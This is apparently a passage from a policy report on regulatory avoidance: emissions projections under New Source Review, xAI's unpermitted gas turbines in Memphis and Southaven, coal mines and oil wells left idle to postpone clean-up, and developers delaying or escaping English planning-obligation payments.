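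Under that policy, an operator could project no increase, hold its emissions down and expect EPA not to take enforcement action. The protection was incomplete because a memorandum on enforcement does not change the regulations or bind a court, and states and private groups can bring their own cases. The avoidance is substantive as long as the operator holds its emissions down. But an intention to manage emissions is much weaker than the cap on a synthetic minor source. The operator can abandon that intention when electricity prices rise, and the duty to keep records of the results, where it applies, normally ends after five or ten years.

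### How power plants responded to the threat of enforcement

In 1999 the federal government sued the owners of 46 power plants, accusing them of modifying old units without going through New Source Review. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2009), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, studied how utilities responded to these lawsuits and to the expectation of them. They first estimated each plant's probability of being named in a lawsuit, which was higher for plants with large past emissions and investments. This suggests that EPA looked for heavily polluting plants whose owners had spent enough to rebuild them.

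The authors then compared changes in emissions at plants with different probabilities of being sued. Just before the lawsuits, emissions fell by about 10 percent at plants whose probability was one standard deviation higher. This comparison controls for changes that affected all plants equally, but it controls less well for changes that affected large polluters in particular, such as the stricter phase of the national acid-rain programme that began in 2000.

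If the threat of a lawsuit did cause the fall, the plants cut their pollution without meeting the duty. Polluting less in 1999 does not make up for an owner's failure to obtain a permit years earlier, but it may make the plant a less likely target for a lawsuit. The neighbours still benefited, though they would probably have gained more from modern controls, which a plant cannot switch off when the government stops pressing for cuts.

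### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI, the artificial intelligence company founded by Elon Musk, opened a data centre called Colossus in South Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024. It powered the site partly with gas turbines of its own. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), it installed 35 of them without any permit. The centre represents opponents of the project, but the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, also reports more than 30 temporary turbines, running under what it calls a "364-day exemption".

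The Clean Air Act contains no exemption for power plants that stay less than a year. The one-year figure seems to come from the federal definition of a nonroad engine, a category meant for machines such as portable generators and construction equipment. Nonroad engines do not count as stationary sources, but a portable engine generally loses this status if it stays in one place for more than twelve months. If an operator replaces one engine with another that does the same job, the time both engines spend there is added together.

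Local groups disputed the exemption as early as August 2024, when the Memphis coalition sent the Shelby County Health Department its *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024). In July 2025, about a year after the data centre opened, the department granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines. According to the NAACP's brief, the permit requires best available control technology for those turbines. The NAACP appealed, and says the department told objectors that the unpermitted turbines were exempt as nonroad engines. A county board voted six to one to end the appeal.

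The regulations give good reason to think that a large turbine cannot be a nonroad engine at all, in which case the twelve-month period is irrelevant. The definition of a nonroad engine excludes engines subject to EPA's performance standards for new stationary equipment, and those standards cover gas turbines above a modest size, including ones mounted on a vehicle for portability. In a rule published on 15 January 2026, EPA noted that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources.

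### The second site, in Southaven

By then xAI was building a larger data centre, Colossus 2, and had put its power plant about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to the NAACP's brief, which draws on public records, xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about its plans for temporary turbines on 25 July 2025. Four days later the department replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines needed no permit. The department considered them "mobile" because each would stay attached to a trailer, and "temporary" because each was meant to stay for less than twelve months.

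xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech had 18 turbines on the site by the end of August, 27 by December and 33 by mid-April 2026. An engineer working for the NAACP calculated that the 33 turbines could emit 2,508 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, ten times the 250-ton threshold. Only the 14 smallest had appropriate controls for smog-forming pollution. These are the figures of one side in a lawsuit, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to make the plant a minor source.

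xAI could not have solved its problem with an operating cap that it actually followed. On the same figures, the 33 turbines would have had to stop after about 870 hours, or 36 days, each year to stay below 250 tons, and a data centre needs power all the time. The exemption removed the need for a cap by relabelling the turbines. It also rested on a stated intention, which does not count under the rules on potential to emit. The NAACP objects in its brief that neither xAI nor the department cited any legal authority for exempting temporary sources. Mississippi's own regulations provide a permit for facilities that will be at a site only temporarily.

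xAI gained time. MZX applied on 22 August 2025 for a permit for a different, permanent set of turbines, and received it on 11 March 2026. Without the exemption, the data centre would have had to do without this power for more than six months while the state considered the application, and for longer while the company built the plant.

Comparing the two fleets gives a rough idea of how much extra pollution the exemption allowed in the neighbourhood. The 27 turbines on site in December had a capacity of at least 495 megawatts and could emit 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 3.5 tons per megawatt. Campbell (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines* that the permanent plant will have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. In its own study, MZX estimates the plant's emissions at almost 425 tons, or about 0.35 tons per megawatt. Per unit of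 capacity, the exempt turbines could emit about ten times as much as the permitted ones, so by this measure the operator avoided the permit requirement without keeping emissions low.

### What happened when the twelve months ended

By July 2026 there were 69 temporary turbines in Southaven, according to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* with MZX. The first were about to reach their twelve-month limit, and the permanent plant was late. The department had described the exemption as "contingent" on the turbines being mobile and temporary, according to Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. The order of 30 July nevertheless let 13 turbines run past the limit, three of them for up to five more months. The company plans to remove all 69 by July 2027, Campbell reports.

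Mississippi counted the twelve months separately for each turbine. By adding turbines throughout the first year, the company could draw power from "temporary" units at the same site for nearly two years, even without the extensions. Before the order, the NAACP had warned in its brief of "perpetual exemptions on an installment plan". The turbines now have removal dates, so the arrangement is less open-ended than that phrase suggests. Coal mine owners have kept a temporary status for much longer.

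### The lawsuit and the position in late 2026

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. It asked the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best available controls and impose penalties for every day of violation. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the government called the data centre a matter of "paramount national security" and argued that enforcing the Act was the job of a federal agency. In October Judge Debra Brown let the government join but refused to dismiss the case. She wrote that Congress had intended to let individuals sue even when federal and state governments declined to enforce the law.

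On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), she held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air plan, and that the department's July 2025 letter did not exempt them. The ruling damages xAI more than a refusal to dismiss usually does, because it settles a legal question on which the company's defence largely depended. It does not establish how much the turbines emit or what penalty xAI should pay. The department still maintains that the turbines comply with state rules.

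The turbines could keep running because the judge had not yet decided whether to order them to stop. In November Mississippi's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines, as Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*. SpaceX now owns xAI. On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss the case, according to Setty (2026) in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

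The turbines are due to leave by July 2027, and an appeal could easily take longer than that. A court could still impose penalties after they are gone, and under Mississippi's rules the later permit for the permanent plant does not excuse the company for building the first plant without a permit. But for a company racing to open a data centre, a fine paid years later may cost less than waiting for the permit.

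## Coal mines and oil wells: pausing to postpone clean-up

Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, a US coal company must restore the land it mines, a process called reclamation. The company must do part of this work while it is still mining, but the rest is triggered only when mining stops for good. A company that describes a stoppage as temporary can therefore leave open pits and waste piles largely as they are, and federal rules set no limit on how long a temporary stoppage may last.

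### Duties during mining, during a pause and after closure

The Act requires companies to reclaim land "as contemporaneously as practicable" with mining, which means refilling and grading the ground behind them as they move across a site. In 1991 the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE), the federal agency that oversees coal mining, set deadlines for rough grading to make this requirement more definite. Two industry associations sued, and the agency suspended the deadlines the next year. In November 2025 it moved to delete them as obsolete (Federal Register, 2025).

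The rule on permanent closure, in eCFR's *Cessation of operations*, is stricter. A company that stops operating for good must backfill or otherwise permanently reclaim every area it affected, and remove the buildings and equipment that are no longer needed.

To pause for 30 days or more, the company only has to send the regulator a notice. According to FindLaw's *Cessation of operations*, the notice must state how many acres the company has affected, how far it has reclaimed them, and which work, such as water treatment and monitoring, will continue during the pause. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Cessation of operations; temporary* also requires the company to secure its facilities and keep complying with its permit. OSMRE chose 30 days in 1979 because short stoppages for bad weather, strikes or weak demand were common, and regulators could seldom do anything useful about them in less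 time.

An Oklahoma official later asked how long a stoppage could last and still count as temporary. A local operator had stopped mining part of its site and claimed to be waiting for technology that could cope with wet ground. OSMRE's *COALEX State Inquiry Report* (1994) found no answer in the Act's legislative history, the Interior Department's decisions or the court cases. Under a 1987 agency directive, a pause ended when mining resumed, when the company failed to apply to renew its permit, or when a state's own time limit expired. In a state without a time limit, a company could stay paused by renewing its permit.

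### How many mines are idle

In 2019 the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation, used the Mine Safety and Health Administration's records of mine status to find more than 150 idle coal mines that had not produced for years. The total was 415 idle coal operations, about half of them in Central Appalachia, when shorter pauses and related facilities such as processing plants were included. The investigation also found several dozen long-idle uranium mines, about 120 quarries and five western gold mines.

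The Center thought its coal count was probably too low, because state and federal records are incomplete and hard to compare. For example, records conflict on a uranium mine in Colorado, one of the sites environmentalists call "zombie mines". Mine-safety records list it as abandoned, the Department of Energy considers it actively leased, and state records show that its owner switched the permit out of "final reclamation".

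During a pause, a company digs up no more land, but the damage can get worse on land it has already dug up and must clean up. Davie Ransdell, a retired Kentucky mine inspector, told the Center that the longer a surface mine lies exposed, the more likely acid is to leak into streams, ponds of polluted runoff to overflow and waste dams to become unstable. She recalled a mine that spent ten years in temporary cessation because its underground workings were on fire. A pause is formal avoidance for as long as it lasts, and if the company goes bankrupt in the meantime, it may never do the clean-up.

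### The Justice companies

US Senator Jim Justice and his family idled more coal permits than any other owners in the country, according to the Center. In August 2019, when Justice was governor of West Virginia, their companies had 33 idle mines and an idle preparation plant. Fifteen of these operations had been idle for at least three years, and two in Virginia had been idle on and off since 1984. A spokesman called idling permits "standard practice" in the industry and said the companies had reclaimed several thousand acres in recent years.

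One of the companies, A&G Coal, has three mines in Wise County, Virginia, that produced about 1.5 million tons of coal a year in their first decade. Production then fell sharply and eventually stopped. By the time environmental groups sued in January 2023, the mines had disturbed more than 3,300 acres. Southern Appalachian Mountain Stewards' *A&G Looney Ridge Lawsuit Settlement* quotes a statement from the groups saying that only just over 900 of those acres had been regraded and replanted, most of them almost a decade earlier.

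A&G settled at once and agreed to finish cleaning up the three sites by September 2023, March 2024 and January 2026. Legal Newsline's *Justice-owned company settles coal mine reclamation claims* reports that these dates were later than the ones A&G had already agreed with Virginia. However, the groups could now enforce them in court. If A&G missed a deadline, it could no longer remove coal from the three sites. The sites had produced no coal in recent years, so this ban would hurt A&G less than it would hurt the operator of a working mine.

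In 2026, after the last deadline, Cromer, DeVaughan and colleagues wrote in *Reclaiming Coal Mines* that Looney Ridge, one of the three mines, was still neither producing coal nor undergoing significant reclamation. They work for advocacy groups, two of which had sued A&G. They also counted at least 7,000 acres in this condition across Virginia, held by seven companies.

### The John Henry mine

Pacific Coast Coal Company stopped mining coal at the John Henry mine in Black Diamond, Washington, in 1999, leaving two open pits and four piles of waste rock. According to OSMRE's *Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement Denies Mining Permit* (2010), the company said from 2002 to 2008 that it intended to resume mining, and the agency renewed its permits on that basis. In those years the company signed no sales contracts and produced no coal. An air-permit authority would have ignored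 the company's stated intention because it was unenforceable.

In April 2009 OSMRE finally told Pacific Coast to obtain a contract to sell coal or submit a plan to reclaim the site. This was a much better test, since a company with real prospects of reopening should be able to find a buyer. The company challenged the agency's order to stop delaying, but Robert Holt, an Interior Department judge, ruled against it, according to a separate Center for Public Integrity article on the mine. He acknowledged that no regulation explicitly required reclamation after a long pause, but held that temporary cessation did not let a company postpone it indefinitely. Pacific Coast had mined nothing for ten years and had "shown no present ability to resume mining or to sell coal".

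Even so, the company did not begin final reclamation for years. In 2010 it asked to mine another 3.5 acres, and OSMRE refused. More disputes over permits and an environmental study followed. In April 2018 the agency approved a new plan to resume mining, with a limit of about 18 months, according to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Pacific Coast Coal Company*. The company could not find a market and began final reclamation in 2019, twenty years after it last produced coal. Its general manager blamed federal regulators for not letting the mine reopen.

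The mine became legally bound to close permanently only in 2021, under a different law. Puget Soundkeeper's *Black Diamond Coal Mine Agrees to Permanent Closure* (2021) announced the settlement of a lawsuit in which the group accused the company of discharging polluted stormwater without a valid permit for nearly seven years. The duty not to pollute streams applied whether the mine was open, paused or closed, so the company could not postpone it by pausing the mine.

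### Two failed federal reforms

OSMRE had recognised the problem long before. Its *Rules Proposed for Temporary Cessation of Coal Mine Operations* (1991) set out standards to prevent operators from using inactive status to avoid or unduly delay reclamation. An operator would have had to apply for permission to pause, pass an inspection and undergo periodic reviews. Some state agencies and the mining industry called the proposal unnecessary, and the government withdrew it in October 1992 as part of a campaign to reduce the burden of regulation.

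By 2010, a majority of the state and federal agencies that answered an OSMRE survey had had problems with temporary cessation, and most states wanted a time limit on it. An internal report that year found that operators needed only minimal justification for a pause. They did not have to say how much coal remained or prove that the mine complied with its permit, and nobody rechecked whether the owner could afford the clean-up.

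OSMRE began a second attempt in 2011. Joe Pizarchik, then its director, told the Center that Holt's ruling helped because it showed that ten years was not temporary. But the agency was short of staff and money, and was also writing a large rule to protect streams from mining. It had still not finished the rule on idle mines when the Trump administration took office in 2017 and stopped the work two months later.

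### Mines that are active only on paper

A company may not need to declare a pause. In Kentucky, a mine can keep active status indefinitely as long as coal remains on the permit. Appalachian Citizens' Law Center, an advocacy group, compared the status of surface-mine permits with their production in *Mine Reclamation Crisis Broadens as Nearly Forty Percent of “Active” Mines* (2024). It called a permit "functionally abandoned" if the state listed it as active but the mine was neither producing coal nor in reclamation status. Nearly 40 percent of active permits (48 of 126, according to the news report *Congressional office agrees to investigate ‘zombie’ coal mines in Kentucky*) had produced nothing since 2020. These permits covered almost 12,000 acres of disturbed land, and 27 of them had been unproductive for more than five years.

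In 2019 a Kentucky official told the Center for Public Integrity that the state was not concerned about temporary cessation, because only 10 percent of its coal permits were idle. That figure would leave out any mine that produces no coal but keeps its active status.

Appalachian Citizens' Law Center's *Reclamation on Hundreds of Kentucky Coal Mine Permits* (2025) reviewed mines further along, covering 408 permits that were no longer active and had not produced coal for at least 18 months. Reclamation has three phases, and the company gets back part of its bond after each. Only 55 percent of the permits had completed the first phase, which mainly involves stabilising the ground and controlling drainage. The group estimated that a company could reasonably finish all three phases in six years, but 333 of the 408 permits had produced no coal for at least that long and still had unfinished reclamation.

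The review left out active mines, so its percentages do not describe all of Kentucky's mines. Still, they show that ending a pause may not be enough to get a mine cleaned up. The rules set a period for the first phase but no enforceable deadline for the other two, so a company can begin reclamation and then work very slowly.

### The operators' case for waiting

Mine owners argue that prices rise and fall, and that closing a mine during a slump can destroy a business that would have recovered. OSMRE accepted much of this argument even when it proposed stricter rules in 1991. It saw no sense in forcing a company to fill in an unfinished mine if that would make the remaining coal too expensive to recover, or if the company would later have to dig up the restored land. George Glasier, who owns idle uranium mines in Colorado, told the Center that reviving the industry after a shutdown could take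 10 or 15 years.

This is a good argument for a pause of two or three years. In 1991 the average pause was 2.3 years, according to OSMRE, although some lasted five years or more. The argument is much weaker for mines that have stayed idle for decades, even when prices rose. Coal prices reached record highs in 2022, but the Kentucky mines in the 2024 analysis still produced nothing. Some owners may have lacked the workers or money to reopen in time, but they are unlikely to reopen when coal is cheaper.

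Demand has also been falling for a long time. US coal production dropped by a third in the decade before the Center's investigation, and WEKU's *Kentucky coal production fell 14% in 2024, mines now under 100* (2025) reports another steep fall in Kentucky, to 24.3 million tons. The recovery that would allow an idled mine to reopen may therefore never happen.

The argument about jobs has a similar weakness. Coal operations that had been idle for at least three years employed 85 percent fewer full-time workers than they had a year before the pause. Some union contracts give miners a right to return if a mine reopens, but that right is worth little if the mine stays closed. Restoring the land would provide some work straight away.

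### Time limits and how to restart the clock

States may set their own limits on pauses. In 1991 OSMRE approved a Pennsylvania rule that limits a pause to 90 days, or 180 with the regulator's approval, and allows longer periods only for seasonal shutdowns and strikes. West Virginia had a three-year limit for surface mines at the time. Other states barred their regulators from adopting rules stricter than the federal ones, and the Center found that most long-term idling occurs in those states. Coal has also declined most in some of them, so the finding does not prove that caps prevent long-term idling. A cap may also have gaps. In West Virginia, a Justice mine paused in 2010 was still paused in 2019, perhaps because the limit did not cover it or because the state had extended the pause.

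Uranium mines follow state rules, which vary even more. Colorado allows a pause of up to ten years and New Mexico up to twenty, while Utah allows an indefinite one for "good cause". In July 2019, thirty years after Glasier's Van 4 mine last produced ore, a state court held that the mine had exceeded Colorado's limit on temporary cessation.

New Mexico's limit was less effective at Mount Taylor, a mine idle since 1990. The state didn't issue the first standby permit until 1999, so the first nine idle years didn't count toward the limit. In December 2017, less than two years before the limit would have expired, the state let the mine return to active status, although the owner said it needed eight years to restart production. The state explained that it had approved the change to allow partial reclamation, because a company cannot carry out clean-up while a mine is on standby. A court upheld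 the decision. Allowing clean-up during standby would have been simpler, since the owner would not have needed a change of status that also stopped time from counting toward the limit.

### Idle oil and gas wells

An oil or gas well that has reached the end of its life must be plugged with cement to keep oil, gas and salt water from leaking into groundwater or the air. In most US states, this duty begins after a set period without production. Texas generally gives operators one year but grants extensions to those that meet certain conditions. Pennsylvania presumes a well is abandoned after twelve months unless the owner obtains inactive status, which lasts five years and can be renewed. The state is much stricter about idle coal mines.

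The owner of a nearly exhausted well can often pump a little oil from it, so regulators have to specify how much production makes an inactive well count as active again. In Texas, a well that has been inactive for a year regains active status after producing only a few barrels a month for at least three months. In California, a well becomes idle after 24 months without production and remains idle until it has produced for six months in a row. This makes it harder to end a well's idle status by pumping briefly, but an owner willing to run the well at a small loss for half a year can still do it.

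The cost of waiting matters as much as the time limit. Under a 2016 California law, an operator could keep a well idle for an annual fee that began at $150 and reached $1,500 only after twenty years. If plugging the well costs $70,000 and the operator can earn 5 percent on its money, each year of delay is worth $3,500, more than twice the highest fee. California raised the fees in 2024 and required operators to plug idle wells faster. A 2025 Texas law will restrict extensions from September 2027 for wells that are more than 25 years old and have been inactive for more than 15 years.

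### How a bond changes the incentive

Financial assurance is money or a bond that a company provides in advance so that the regulator can pay for the clean-up if the company does not do it. Before mining starts, a coal company must show that it can cover the full cost of the clean-up, and it gets the bond back when the clean-up is complete (Taxpayers for Common Sense, *Overview of Federal Coal Program*, 2025). If the company forfeits the bond, the money goes towards the clean-up.

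Suppose the clean-up costs $10 million and the company can earn 5 percent a year on its money. Postponing the work for a year is worth $500,000, minus whatever the company pays to keep the bond in place. A surety, an insurer that guarantees the work, might charge 2 percent of the bond each year. For simplicity, the table excludes fines and site upkeep, and assumes that a surety that pays out can recover the money from the company.

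| Financial assurance | Gain from one year's delay | Gain from abandoning the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $10 million |
| $4 million surety bond | $420,000 | $6 million |
| $10 million surety bond | $300,000 | none |
| $10 million cash deposit without interest | none | none |

A bond that covers the full cost of clean-up removes the reason to abandon the site, but a company may still gain by waiting. The U.S. Department of the Interior considered the John Henry mine's bond adequate, according to its page on Washington's mines, yet the pits stayed open for two decades. A cash deposit would discourage delay as well as abandonment, but it would tie up so much money that some companies could not afford to mine. Regulators can also require more security during a pause, as Virginia does after six months for mines in its shared bond pool.

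Bonds are often much too small to cover clean-up. The Rural Blog's *Appalachia needs billions to clean up old mines* (2021) reports an estimate by the environmental group Appalachian Voices that reclaiming mines closed or idled since 1977 in seven states would cost $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion. The states held $3.8 billion in bonds. The minimum bond for a federal oil lease, which can contain many wells, was $10,000 from 1960 until 2024, when the government raised it to $150,000.

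Virginia lets coal companies pay fees into its pool instead of posting bonds for the full cost. Cromer and colleagues report that the pool held $13.2 million in 2024, according to a study for the state, while A&G's clean-up liabilities alone exceeded $190 million. Some of A&G's mines have only self-bonds, which rest on the company's own finances and are likely to be worthless if it fails. Virginia banned new self-bonds in 2014 but still accepts old ones, including A&G's, even though a senior A&G official has said the company is $41 million in debt. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has recommended ending self-bonding nationally, but Congress had not done so as of February 2026.

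When a company fails and the bond is too small, a state must find the money elsewhere or leave the land as it is. Blackjewel, a coal company whose owner had idled many of his mines, filed for bankruptcy in July 2019. In March 2021 a court let it abandon its clean-up duties at 33 Kentucky mines immediately and allowed six months to find new owners for another 171 permits in four states, according to the Sierra Club (2021). The Kentucky Reclamation Guaranty Fund helps cover such shortfalls. Its income comes partly from a fee on each ton of coal mined, so it collects less as production falls, when more companies are likely to fail.

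A small bond also makes regulators reluctant to act. If Kentucky revokes an idle mine's permit, the company may walk away and leave the state with a clean-up it cannot afford. The Appalachian Citizens' Law Center suggests that this fear discourages strict enforcement. Waiting another year costs the regulator little at first, but the clean-up can become more expensive while the bond stays the same unless the regulator increases it.

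## Housing developments: payments due at the nth home

New homes bring more children to local schools and more cars onto local roads. In England, a developer can commit to offsetting these effects through a planning obligation under section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990. It might pay towards a school, build a road junction, or provide a share of the homes at below-market prices. Many of these duties fall due only once people have moved into a certain number of homes. The developer decides how fast it builds and when it stops, so it can delay the trigger or never reach it. It may also be able to finish the same homes under a new planning permission that the obligation does not cover.

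### How planning obligations work

A planning obligation can count as a reason for granting permission only if it is necessary to make the development acceptable, directly related to the development, and fairly related to it in scale and kind. The developer enters into the obligation by a deed, which is separate from the permission. Holgate (2020) explains in *Norfolk Homes Ltd v North Norfolk District Council & Anor* that councils normally issue permission only after the landowner has signed the deed, because a landowner who already has permission does not have to sign. The obligation also binds later owners of the land.

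Chichester District Council's *Planning Obligations and Affordable Housing SPD*, a guidance document, lists four established triggers: the signing of the agreement, the start of the development, its substantial completion, and its first occupation or use. Norton Rose Fulbright also lists the occupation of a particular home, such as the 50th, and anniversaries of the start. A developer can hardly build anything without meeting the signing and start triggers, since digging a foundation trench normally counts as a start. It has much more control over when, or whether, the 50th home is occupied.

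A council can attach a payment to the 50th home in two ways. It can require the developer to pay when residents occupy that home, or forbid anyone to occupy it until the developer has paid. The ban is a negative obligation, a duty not to take a step until something else has happened.

If the developer only has a duty to pay, residents have already moved in when the money falls due, and the council may then have to pursue a debt from a company with little money left. If the agreement instead bans occupation before payment, the home must stay empty until the council receives the money, and the council can ask a court for an injunction if the developer lets people move in anyway.

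Agreements often combine duties to pay or build with limits on further development. At Chilmington Green, a site for up to 5,750 homes in Kent, the main developer has duties to pay and to build. The planning inspector Kean (2026) writes in *Appeal Decisions* that the agreement also restricts every owner from building or occupying more of the development until certain preconditions are met.

### Stopping at 99 homes

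Suppose a developer has permission to build 200 homes and agrees to contribute £5,000 per home, or £1 million in total, towards school places. The whole sum is due when the 100th home is occupied, and the developer stops building after 99.

A developer that stops at 99 homes complies with the agreement, whether it imposes a duty to pay when the 100th home is occupied or a ban on occupying that home before paying. The choice of wording matters only if the developer goes on to the 100th home. If it stops, the local authority must find school places for the children in the 99 homes without the £495,000 that those homes would have contributed at £5,000 each.

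| What the developer does | Duty to pay at the 100th occupation | Ban on the 100th occupation until payment |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at 99 homes | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
| Fills the 100th home and pays | Council receives £1 million when residents move in | Council receives £1 million before residents move in |
| Fills the 100th home without paying | Council must pursue the debt | Council can also seek an injunction against occupation |

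The avoidance is substantive for the 101 homes that the developer never builds, because they add no pupils to schools, but it is formal for the 99 occupied homes, where children still need school places.

The council cannot easily make the developer continue building. In Richards (2015), *R (Robert Hitchins Limited) v Worcestershire County Council*, the Court of Appeal considered a site with permission for 200 homes on which a developer builds only 150. Those 150 homes remain lawful. The council can sometimes serve a completion notice, which ends the permission if the developer does not finish within a further period, but the notice does not make the contribution due. The prevention doctrine in contract law would not help the council either, unless the developer had promised to finish the site.

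Stopping is usually an expensive way to avoid a payment. At 99 homes, the developer gives up its profit on 101 homes to save £1 million, so it gains only if it would have made less than about £9,900 on each. A later trigger gives the developer a stronger reason to stop just before it. If the trigger were the 190th home, only 11 homes would remain, and the developer would gain by stopping if its profit were below about £90,900 a home.

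There seems to be no published evidence on how often developers deliberately stop just short of a trigger. Councils could check their records, since they already track occupations against triggers. A cluster of sites stuck at 49 or 99 homes would suggest that developers are doing this, although a fall in house prices can also stop a site at those numbers.

At Chilmington Green, the developers built slowly rather than stopping just short of a trigger. They forecast 250 to 300 homes a year, and the first residents arrived in September 2019. By the planning inquiry in 2025, fewer than 400 homes were occupied, although the forecast implied well over 1,000. Slow building postpones every later payment, whether or not the developer intends it to.

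### Hitchins: the same homes under a second permission

In June 2012 the developer Robert Hitchins applied to build up to 200 homes on a former hospital site in Worcester. Worcestershire County Council wanted about £1.05 million towards the Worcester Transport Strategy, a package of improvements for the wider area. The figure was based on £653.80 for each of the 1,600 trips the council expected from the site.

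Hitchins believed the demand was unlawful but could not afford a long dispute. According to *Robert Hitchins Ltd, R (on the Application of) v Worcestershire County Council* (Hickinbottom, 2014), falling land values had brought the company close to breaching the terms of its bank loans, and it needed planning permission quickly to sell the site. It offered £250,000, which the county refused, and then £4,530 a home, which the city council accepted in December 2012. For the 181 homes in the detailed plans, this came to £819,930. The company was to pay £273,310 by the start of work, the same amount when half the homes were occupied, and the rest when three-quarters were occupied.

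Hitchins's barrister later said that the company had always intended to challenge the payment, but there was no evidence that it had told either council. In March 2013 it sold the site to BDW, a housebuilder, for just over £7.2 million. Hitchins remained responsible for the transport payments under the sale contract. BDW agreed that Hitchins could apply for a second, otherwise identical permission that did not require the payments, and that BDW would switch to it if the application succeeded.

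BDW began work in October 2013, and Hitchins paid the first instalment the next month. In January 2014 a planning inspector granted the second permission. He accepted that the homes would add to congestion, but he found that their own effect would not be severe and that the evidence did not show that the payment was fairly related to the development. BDW then formally undertook to stop relying on the first permission, with effect from 18 September 2014. In late October residents were living in 63 homes, well short of the 91 that made up half the site.

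The High Court held that Hitchins owed no more instalments. A developer with two permissions for the same land can choose between them, unless work under one makes it impossible to comply with the other. In an earlier case, a man who had built one bungalow could not use another permission to build a second, because that permission required the land around the second bungalow to be a smallholding. Here the two permissions allowed exactly the same homes, so BDW could switch partway through. The county council objected that nothing on the site showed which permission the builders were using, but Hickinbottom relied on BDW's written undertaking. Since BDW had switched before residents occupied half the homes, the triggers for the last two instalments, worth £546,620, had never occurred under the first permission.

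The Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the decision in October 2015. The county council argued that BDW had circumvented the statutory procedure for changing a planning obligation. Under that procedure, an owner needs the council's agreement during the first five years. After that, it can apply for a change and appeal a refusal. Richards answered that Hitchins accepted the original obligation and any instalment already triggered, but was entitled to seek another permission without that obligation.

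Hitchins escaped the charge even though BDW built the same homes, with the same traffic. It has a good argument that the council should not have imposed the charge, because an independent inspector had held an inquiry and found the payment unjustified. An AI company, by contrast, can rewrite its own safety framework without any outside decision. The result for Hitchins still depended heavily on timing. If BDW had filled 91 homes before the switch, Hitchins would have owed another £273,310, although the inspector's objections to the payment would have been just as strong.

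### Norfolk Homes: an obligation tied to one permission

In the Norfolk Homes case, no inspector had found the obligation unjustified. In 2012 North Norfolk District Council gave permission for up to 85 homes in the town of Holt. The landowner agreed to make 45 percent of them affordable housing and to contribute to services such as the library and high school. The deed defined the development as the one built under the 2012 permission.

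The council later granted two more permissions under section 73 of the Act, which lets a developer carry out an approved development under different conditions. The first, in 2013, let 15 homes instead of 12 use one of the access roads. The second, in 2015, changed the energy requirements. Each was legally a new permission that left the original in place. The council did not ask for a new deed either time.

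Norfolk Homes, which had bought the land, started work in June 2018 under the 2015 permission. The two earlier permissions expired that August, and the company asked the High Court to declare that it owed nothing under the 2012 deed.

The council argued that the deed should cover later versions of the same permission, or that the court should imply words to that effect. Holgate rejected both arguments. The wording was clear, and the council's barrister had found no authority for reading planning documents so as to stop developers avoiding their obligations. The deed worked for the 2012 permission, so it did not need extra words. The council could have protected itself in 2015 by refusing to issue the new permission until the owner signed another deed.

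Holgate also thought automatic coverage could work against councils. If a council's policy had changed to require more affordable housing, an old deed might hold the council to the lower figure. That is a fair reason not to imply the words in every agreement, but it does not improve the outcome for the public in Holt. Norfolk Homes did not dispute that a council would normally require much the same contributions for a revised permission. If the company finished the site under the 2015 permission without seeking another, the two local authorities would lose all those contributions because of a missing deed. This would be formal avoidance, with as many homes as before and the same need for affordable housing.

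### Westbury and the unbuilt hotel

A negative obligation can affect a company that has no control over the work required. Building, a trade magazine, reports that Berkeley Homes agreed to build a hotel alongside a housing development. The agreement required the hotel to be "substantially complete" before anyone occupied the 50th home. Berkeley then sold the housing site to a company that became part of Westbury, another housebuilder, but kept the duty to build the hotel. Berkeley could not find an operator and had not started the hotel when Westbury reached the 50th home.

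Westbury had willing buyers but could not let them move in for three months, until the courts resolved the dispute. Its solicitor said the Court of Appeal's decision meant the council could not block occupation of the last 19 homes and would have to pursue Berkeley. *Building* reports that the court considered the site substantially complete by the 50th occupation. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the hotel did not exist, so the magazine may have simplified the court's reasoning.

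Separating the homes from the hotel left the council with a claim against Berkeley but no homes to hold back. The Chilmington agreement expressly addresses this problem. According to Hodson Developments' *Statement of Case* (2023), the restrictions bind all owners until the related duty is complete, even those that have done their own share. This protects the council, but a small builder can end up with empty homes because a larger one has not paid.

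### Why developers want to pay later

A developer buys land and builds roads before it sells any homes, so an early contribution usually means more borrowing. Borrowing £1 million at 8 percent to pay two years earlier costs about £166,000 in interest. Contributions normally rise with a price index, which reduces the gain from waiting. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that some developers with enough cash pay before the trigger to avoid the increase.

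Hodson, the main developer at Chilmington Green, asked to change its obligations, saying the site had become unviable. It blamed planning delays, late utility connections, the pandemic and slower building, and denied that it was trying to protect its profit. It said that in many cases it wanted to "defer (rather than avoid)" the obligations to lower its peak debt. But it was also seeking to cut its costs by about £99 million, according to *Viability Consequences of Planning Obligations Not Material to the Determination* (2026), an article from the barristers' chambers Francis Taylor Building.

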